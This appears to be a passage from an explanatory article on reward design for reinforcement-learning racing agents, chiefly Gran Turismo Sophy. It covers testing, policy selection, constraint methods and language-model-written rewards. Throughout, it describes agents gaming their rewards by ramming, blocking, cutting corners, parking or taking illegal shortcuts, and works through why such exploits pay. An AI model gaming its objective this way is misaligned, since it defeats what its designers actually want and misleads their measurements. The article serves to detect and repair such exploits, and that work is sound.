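| Parking before a hard corner | Crash penalties fall | Runs end at the same place at low speed |

None of these signs proves an exploit. A car may stand still because it has spun, and short runs are normal early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest a test that can settle many such cases. The designer estimates the return for the suspicious drive, then for the same drive changed only enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

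In the logged race, removing one of the repeated passes adds 20 points for progress but loses 50 points for passing. The edited drive scores 30 points less, so the reward favors repeated passing. If an agent crashes at a corner and the version without the crash scores higher, the problem is more likely a lack of skill than a flaw in the reward.

Evaluation works best in separate runs, because an agent in training takes some actions at random. Sophy's developers used 21 PlayStations for racing in traffic and kept one mainly for testing intermediate policies. Their published pseudocode switches off random exploration in those tests and doesn't store the test drives as ordinary training data. But if the car lost control during a test, the program saved the situation just before the mistake and later started training runs from it. This helped the agent learn from its failures, but also let it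 practice parts of its own test. Final tests therefore need situations that were not used in training.

### How Sophy's developers chose a policy

Sophy kept gaining and losing skills even after convergence, when more training no longer improves performance. Wurman and colleagues explain that this happened because the agent kept exploring and each update used a random sample from a changing store of experience. In one slipstream test, the success rate kept rising and falling even with the best training set-up.

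The team therefore saved policies at regular intervals and narrowed them down in five stages before the October 2021 race:

1. Each saved policy drove in one race scenario against other agents. The team kept the policies with the best trade-offs between lap time, off-course driving and collisions.
2. The remaining policies went through a fixed set of scenarios that tested lap speed and skills such as starting and using the slipstream. The team combined the scores in a ranked spreadsheet.
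3. A committee studied the spreadsheet, plots and videos, and picked a small group of policies that seemed competitive and well behaved.
4. Every pair of policies in that group met in a tournament of several races, scored with the event's points system and with collision measures. The committee then chose the policies that seemed most likely to win with few penalties.
5. The finalists raced against test drivers at Polyphony Digital, whose opinions counted in the final decision.

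With this order, people only need to review the few policies that pass the automatic tests. Later stages also test policies in new races, which matters because some will pass an early test by luck. Suppose 1,000 policies each have a 10 percent chance of a collision in any race. After 20 races apiece, about 120 will have had no collisions, even though they are no safer than the rest.

Something similar may have happened in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*. The researchers chose policies that had stayed within a limit on contact time, but these policies had more contact than the human champion in the full test at Sarthe. The researchers attribute this to randomness in the game, since identical starts can lead to very different positions after the first corner. The same randomness could have let the chosen policies meet the limit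 by luck.

### The test before the July race

Just over a week before the July 2021 race, Sony AI learned from a test against Polyphony Digital's racers, and from the racers' feedback, that its agents rammed and blocked opponents. A log of penalties under the hand-written fault rules would not have shown this, because it would have left out collisions that the rules excused. A count of all contact could have revealed the ramming but not the blocking.

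Training runs took 7 to 12 days, so the team could train only one new batch before choosing which policies would race. Those agents avoided disqualification but lost the team event, and further improvements had to wait for the October rematch. A designer with similar training times should leave enough time between the first test with human drivers and the deadline for at least two full training runs (about two to three and a half weeks), plus testing and selection.

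### Opponents absent from training

Training opponents can hide an exploit by adapting to it. Suppose an agent learns to brake sharply mid-corner to hold up the car behind. If it trains against copies of itself, the copies may learn to leave a larger gap, which keeps the contact count low. A human who doesn't expect the move will run into the car. In the study by Geles and colleagues, drones that had trained together showed a related weakness, because they had learned to avoid only their usual partners.

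Testing a driver against one very strong opponent isn't enough to reveal its weaknesses, because in complex games driver A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. For example, a driver who always protects the inside of a corner could stop a faster rival who passes only on the inside, but lose to a slower one who passes on the outside.

Testing a policy against a wide range of opponents takes many races, so *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh et al., 2023) presents a method for finding a small set of opponents that can stand in for a large one. The method first races a sample of policies against every available test opponent. It then searches for a few opponents, and a weight for each, whose combined score is close to the score from the whole set. The search concentrates on the policies for which the smaller test is least accurate, so that an unusual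 future policy is less likely to get a misleading score.

Researchers tested the method on one-on-one races in Gran Turismo 7 with 43 trained agents and three of the game's built-in drivers. To check the predictions, they held back a random fifth of the policies and repeated this 100 times. When they scored the races by wins, the method picked the same two opponents in 90 repetitions. One was evenly matched with the field. The other was weaker and separated the worst policies from the rest, while the best policies almost always beat it. The top three policies were the same whether judged by results against these two opponents or against all 46.

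Predictions were less accurate when a collision set the score for a race to −1. Two opponents may therefore be enough to compare speed but too few to compare fairness. The method is also designed to reproduce an average score, so it could drop the one opponent that exposes a rare exploit. A designer can use the short test to compare many policies, then race the best ones against the full set of opponents and against people.

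### What contact time leaves out

Outcome measures are proxies too. A program can record contact time without judging blame, but contact time is a poor measure of how serious a collision was. A car that hits a rival at a speed difference of 15 m/s and spins it round may touch it for only 0.1 seconds, while two cars that rub gently side by side for a second add ten times as much. A car adds no contact time if it forces a rival onto the grass without touching it, or if it waits at the roadside.

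An agent is less likely to do well on several measures by accident than on one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* recorded collisions, off-track driving, overtaking attempts and finishing position for its Gran Turismo 7 agents. The agents trained to race aggressively collided and left the track significantly more often than agents with the default reward but did not finish significantly higher, so finishing position alone would have hidden most of the difference in driving style.

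Selecting policies by a measure also favours those that exploit it, though less than training on it does. A team that picks the policy with the lowest contact time from thousands will tend to get one that hits other cars only briefly, crowds them without touching, or avoids racing altogether. Keeping at least one measure out of the selection gives the team an independent check.

Stewards can judge behavior that the measures miss, but watching races at random is inefficient. If one race in 100 contains a deliberate-looking push, 20 random races have an 18 percent chance of including one. The team can improve those odds by showing stewards the moments with the highest closing speeds, or those in which a rival left the track beside the agent. Adding a few random clips gives stewards a chance to spot exploits that involve neither.

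## Correcting exploits and replacing hand-set weights

When testing reveals an exploit, raising the penalty that should have prevented it sometimes works, but can also leave the cause untouched or create a new exploit. It is safer to reproduce the exploit, find the term that rewards it, choose a repair, retrain the agent and repeat every earlier test.

### Reproducing the exploit

A designer who can replay an exploit can measure it and later check that it has gone. One way to replay it is to save the state of the race from a few seconds before the exploit and restart the same policy from that point 50 times. The agent has probably learned the behaviour if it recurs in most restarts, whereas a single recurrence is more likely to be due to chance or a software fault.

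Software faults matter more as agents improve. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained agents to drive in simulated traffic. The agents eventually crashed so rarely that any remaining bug accounted for most of the recorded collisions and off-road events. Most of the remaining off-road events came from gaps in the map, some less than 1 mm wide. The team watched videos of the incidents and built recording tools, because they could not fix a bug without the exact steps that produced it. They then counted any point within 15 cm of the road as on the road during training. A larger off-road penalty would only have punished the agents for errors in the map.

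### Finding the term that pays

Comparing each reward term with and without the exploit on the same drive also shows which term is responsible. In the earlier example, the car pushes a rival from 5 m ahead to 20 m behind, with a reward of 3 points per metre gained on the rival and a penalty of 6 points per decision of contact. The car gains 75 points for ground and loses 30 for half a second of contact, so the term for ground gained makes the push worthwhile. Cutting that term's weight would be a poor fix, though, because it would also reduce the 75 points the car earns for a clean pass, which the designer wants to encourage.

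### Choosing a repair

The program could stop counting ground gained during contact and for three seconds afterwards. The push would then lose 30 points, and a clean pass would still earn 75. This change to the measurement leaves the other trade-offs almost unchanged, so it is a good fix to try first.

This correction fails if the new measurement can also be exploited. If the program also ignores ground lost in those three seconds, a car that is about to fall 20 m behind can touch its rival for one decision and lose 6 points instead of 60. The program should therefore withhold only the points for ground gained. Sony AI's hand-written fault rules show how hard it can be to close every loophole.

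**Changing a weight.** Raising the contact penalty from 6 to 16 points per decision makes the half-second push lose 80 points, 5 more than it gains. Weights are easy to change and restore. Changing one is the right repair when every term measures the right thing and only their relative weights are wrong.

But the agent may learn to push more briefly. A 0.3-second push loses only 48 points, so it still gains points overall if it works equally well. To deter a push that lasts one decision, the penalty has to exceed 75 points per decision. An innocent half-second rub then loses more than 375 points, close to the 400 at which the toy car starts slowing down near every rival. A single penalty per collision, however long the contact lasts, avoids this problem.

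**Adding a term.** A new term is the right repair when the reward omits something important, as when Gran Turismo Sophy followed fast cars because passing earned no reward. In the pushing example, the designer could penalize the agent for the time the rival spends off the track after contact. But the new term's weight has to be balanced against all the others. Each pair of terms can allow a bad trade-off, and the number of pairs grows from three with three terms to six with four and 28 with eight.

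Ending the run after heavy contact would make the toy car lose about 400 discounted points without any new penalty. A driver who was not at fault would lose them too, and neither car would practise recovering from a collision.

When a run reaches its time limit, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues add the network's prediction of future reward, so the agent does not learn from the arbitrary cut-off as if it had crashed.

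They also limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, because a long light can make breaking the rules worthwhile. Their agents earn 1 point for reaching a goal, with a discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step. Waiting 60 seconds at a red light just before the goal reduces the value of that point by 18 percent, whereas waiting 10 seconds reduces it by 3 percent. An agent that loses 0.1 points for crossing the stop line therefore gains by running the 60-second light but not the 10-second one. The agents also waited at much longer lights in later tests, but designers can't assume that every habit will carry over like this.

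**Changing the opponents** suits exploits that work against only one kind of rival. If the built-in drivers always give way when pushed, adding rivals that hold their line makes pushing less successful. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made up to 5 percent of their simulated drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply at random, so that the rest would learn to drive defensively. They left the erratic drivers' experience out of the training data.

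New opponents change how often an exploit works, but not how much reward the agent gets when it does. The agent may therefore use the exploit again when it meets a more timid rival. Sony AI found that overly aggressive opponents can also make the agent avoid racing.

### Retraining and repeating the tests

The designer can first test a repair without any training, by rescoring the saved exploit and the corrected drive under the new reward. The exploit should now score lower than the corrected drive, and the new reward should still rank all the earlier pairs of drives correctly.

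After the reward changes, retraining the old policy is quicker than starting over, but that policy already has the behavior the designer wants to remove, and it may not explore enough to find something better. Reusing old experience is less risky, provided the program recalculates the rewards using the new function. Ma and colleagues trained five Gran Turismo agents with and without stored experience from an earlier agent. The stored experience often sped up early learning, and the agents ended up driving similarly with or without it.

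Fixing one exploit can create another, so repeating only the test that failed is not enough. In the earlier toy example, tripling the off-course penalty stopped the car from cutting corners over the grass but made it hit rivals instead. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues caught such side effects in their own software by repeatedly training new policies in simplified simulators. Training in the smallest, which had one car, took less than 20 minutes. A racing designer could run a similar check with one corner and one scripted rival.

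One training run without the exploit is weak evidence that a repair has worked. If an exploit appears in one run out of five, a single run has an 80 percent chance of missing it. A 95 percent chance of seeing it requires 14 runs, which take more than three months of computing at a week per run. Small simulators and saved drives are therefore the only practical way to test most repairs often.

### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

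A repaired reward may also stop working well when the designer changes the learning algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using the small grid world where an agent must find food and water. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger, then changed the discount factor and ranked the functions again.

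The rankings under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function produced about 12,600 well-fed steps over all of training with a factor of 0.99, and about 94,300 with 0.8. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions and four learning algorithms, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

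Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least one layout of the grid. A common mistake was to score each situation by how good it looked, without considering how the reward would add up over time. Some agents could then earn the most reward by staying at the water and drinking forever. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

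These results come from a single simple task. The scores cover the whole of training, so a reward ranks low if agents learn the right behaviour from it slowly. The results are a good reason to repeat the tests after any change to the discount factor, network or algorithm, though they don't show that racing rewards are equally fragile. Later checks such as the trajectory alignment coefficient compare the reward with human preferences directly, so the choice of learning algorithm does not affect them.

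### Setting limits instead of weights

A designer may find it easier to say how often a car may leave the track than to say how many points that should cost. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer set the limit and the training program find the price. At each step, the agent receives

reward − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − …

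where each C is 1 if an unwanted event is happening and 0 otherwise, and each λ is that event's current price. After each batch of experience, the program updates the price:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured rate − limit)

The price rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it stays within it, but never drops below zero.

Roy and colleagues first measured how well hand-set weights worked in a video-game navigation task. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off lava 99 percent of the time and keeping some energy, also 99 percent of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement. When the marker was the only requirement, every weight met it. With the marker and the lava, only 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did the main task well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did.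 A finer search might have found one that worked, but it would have needed more training runs.

With adjustable penalty weights, the agent could meet any one of five requirements and still reach the goal. When it had to meet all five, it did so but never learned to reach the goal. A racing agent could fail in the same way by parking, since a parked car neither leaves the track nor hits anyone. Roy and colleagues solved the problem by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99 percent of runs. They also kept the weights from growing indefinitely, because one impossible requirement had pushed its weight so high that learning collapsed. With these changes, an agent on a larger map met four requirements after up to 50 million steps.

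The designer still has to choose the limits and define the events. *Correlated Proxies* argues that constrained training in general only moves the difficulty from the reward to the constraints. For example, a rule that misidentifies who caused a collision has the same loopholes whether its penalty is fixed or adjustable.

A limit can also become an allowance, which an agent that learns well will use where it gains most. Suppose the toy car may spend 1 percent of its decisions off the track. The designer means to allow for small mistakes, but cutting the hairpin takes only ten decisions and saves three seconds, so the car can do it on nearly every second lap and stay within the limit.

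Limits on averages have another weakness. Take the three toy drivers from the discussion of fixed weights: the cautious one covers 2,000 m with no contacts, the balanced one 2,160 m with two, and the fast one 2,400 m with four. The limit is two contacts per race, and the price changes by 10 points for each contact above or below it. If the program always picks the driver with the highest score, it goes through these rounds:

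| Round | Price per contact | Best driver | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Fast | 4 |
| 2 | 70 | Fast | 4 |
| 3 | 90 | Fast | 4 |
| 4 | 110 | Cautious | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | Fast | 4 |

From then on, the penalty alternates between 90 and 110 points. The average approaches two contacts per race, but half the races have four. If stewards apply the limit to each race, the unwanted event should be defined as "a race with more than two contacts". The fast driver then incurs the penalty in every race, and once the penalty exceeds 240 points, the balanced driver scores highest.

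### One policy for many weightings

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept the weighted sum but trained a single policy on many versions of it. At the start of each run, their program draws random weights for each driver and gives them to the policy as input. Depending on the draw, a driver loses between 0 and 1 point for running a red light and between 0 and 3 points for a collision, plus a tenth of a point for each metre per second of speed at the collision. The same network therefore controls cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. When controlling a driver, the policy receives that driver's weights but not those of the others, so it also learns to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

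After training, a designer can change the driving style by changing the reward weights given to the agents as input. In one simulated test, agents given weights that put safety first drove among copies of themselves and averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. The test had less random disturbance than training, the agents made decisions more often, and they saw other vehicles as slightly larger than they were.

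For racing, the main advantage of training one policy across weightings is that comparing weights takes less training. Testing ten collision weights with Sophy's methods would take ten training runs of a week or more each. A policy trained across weightings needs one longer run and ten sets of races. The 2026 Gran Turismo agent with adjustable penalty regions around its opponents already uses this idea to vary its aggressiveness.

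People still choose the terms, the range of each weight and the final setting. The safety-first setting already has the collision, off-road and red-light weights at the top of their ranges, so a designer who wanted larger penalties would have to retrain the network or use it with weights it was not trained on. The sweep also cannot find a compromise that is not optimal under any fixed weight, such as the balanced toy driver.

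Weights may have less effect than their names suggest. The team drew 200 random settings, ran them in recorded road scenes and looked for the inputs that best explained the differences in driving. A preference for one side of the lane explained the most, followed by how close the car had to get to its goal. The collision weight was not among the top six, possibly because the scenes offered few chances to collide. A designer should still measure what each setting changes before naming it after a trait such as "aggression".

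### Staying near a trusted policy

A designer who already has an acceptable driver can penalise the new agent for straying too far from that driver's behaviour. Many exploits depend on situations that ordinary drivers rarely enter, such as circling in a lagoon. *Correlated Proxies* turns this observation into a training objective:

average reward per step − λ × √D

D is zero if the agent enters the same situations and takes the same actions in them as often as the trusted policy does. It grows quickly when the agent spends time in situations that the trusted policy rarely enters. A second neural network estimates D by learning to distinguish the agent's experience from the trusted policy's.

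The theory also suggests setting λ to the spread of the rewards that the trusted policy receives, multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward while that policy is driving. A weaker correlation gives a larger λ, so the agent has to stay closer to the trusted policy.

The researchers tested this on the traffic simulation where agents had learned to block a motorway slip road, and on a controller that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The insulin controller's proxy reward put too much weight on saving money. True rewards in the table are in thousands, and values nearer zero are better.

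| Policy | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Penalty for unusual actions only | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Penalising only unusual actions failed in the insulin test because slightly smaller doses each look normal but together lead to dangerous glucose levels. The same could happen in a race, where a series of small steering changes can take a car off the track.

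These results show what the method can do with a well-chosen λ. For each kind of penalty, the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A racing designer has no exact true reward, so people would have to compare the resulting drivers to choose λ. The designer also has to supply the trusted policy.

The penalty discourages good new racing lines as well as exploits, because both are rare in the trusted driver's behavior. Suppose the toy car can circle three targets worth 200 points each, and the trusted driver makes 0.1 percent of its decisions there. An agent that makes 90 percent of its decisions there has a √D of about 28 and gains 1.8 points per decision, so λ must be at least 0.063 to stop it. Now suppose a new line through one corner saves 0.1 seconds a lap, worth 0.008 points per decision. The corner takes up 8 percent of the lap, and the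 trusted driver uses that line on 1 percent of its visits. For an agent that always uses it, √D is about 2.8, so the new line raises the penalized reward only if λ is below 0.003, and no single value of λ can both stop the circling and allow the new line.

Keeping an agent's behaviour close to a trusted driver's is therefore better for protecting sportsmanship than for finding the fastest lap. *SPACeR* (2025) uses human behaviour this way in road driving. It rewards self-play agents for resembling a large model of human driving, because agents that only maximise reward may be unpredictable and fail to coordinate safely with people.

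*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measures how much a little human driving data reduces collisions. Agents trained on 100 maps without it caused collisions with programmed drivers in 28.9 percent of tests. Adding thirty minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8 percent, but adding three hours cut it only to 21.8 percent. Training on 1,000 maps without human data reduced collisions more than either, to 5.8 percent.

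### Letting a language model write the reward

Ma and colleagues (November 2025) automated the trial and error itself. They gave a language model one sentence about winning races, obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, plus a list of the variables that the game makes available. The system then repeated these steps four times:

1. The language model wrote ten reward functions, each with several terms and their weights. If the code failed on random game data, the model corrected it.
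2. A filter kept the five rewards that agreed best with earlier judgements of driving, using the trajectory alignment coefficient.
3. The system trained one agent on each of the five for about a fifth of the usual time.
4. A model that can process video and game data compared every pair of agents. It described their driving in 15-second clips, and a language model read the descriptions and chose the better agent.
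5. A person watched the winner and wrote comments. The language model used these, along with a log of each reward term, to change a weight, rewrite a term, remove one or add one.

The researchers ran the whole process ten times and trained agents on each final reward for the full period. Every agent then raced from last place against 19 built-in drivers on one track, Lago Maggiore. An agent counted as finishing last if its contact time or off-course time exceeded that of the worst of five Sophy agents. The off-course limit was needed because the researchers had seen some agents exploit illegal shortcuts to gain places.

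The researchers compared the full system with one version that tried a single reward per round and another in which a language model wrote the comments instead of a person.

| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average finish than Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments made a clear difference. If they had no effect, a gap as wide as 10 against 3 would occur only about three times in 1,000. Without comments, rewards tended to get worse from round to round. The difference between three agents beating Sophy and one doing so could easily be luck. The limits also favoured Sophy, since all five Sophy agents met them by definition.

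The automatic judge agreed with human judges on 74.14 percent of pairs, nearly as often as the humans agreed with each other (78.54 percent). Its agreement fell to 62.96 percent when it had only video, which was all the humans had. Its input covered at most the first lap or the first three minutes, so it could miss an exploit that appeared later in the race.

The filter probably contributed little. It needed about 100 judgements to predict the better reward clearly more often than chance. Each round produced ten, so the filter had only 30 even in the last round. A team with judgements from earlier projects could benefit from the filter right away.

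The process saves expert work on formulas, but it doesn't save computing time. At ten days for a full run, the 20 shortened runs take about 40 days of machine time, or eight days if five run at once, before the final training begins. People also still have to describe the goal, label the game's variables clearly, set the limits for contact and off-course driving, and watch the winners. The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which newer models have far surpassed, so the process may now need fewer human comments.

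The language model mostly used familiar reward terms, though only 59 percent of the 200 reward functions the researchers examined gave credit for clean overtaking. The functions differed mostly in their weights. When the researchers adjusted the weights of other generated functions to match the best one, their rewards became almost perfectly correlated with its rewards on recorded drives.

Even so, matching the weights did not always produce an equally good driver. The researchers retrained agents on two poor rewards after this adjustment. One agent improved, while the other finished in better positions but spent more time in collisions than an agent trained on the reward that the weights were matched to. In Gran Turismo, as in the toy examples, two rewards can agree on almost every recorded drive and still produce agents that race differently.
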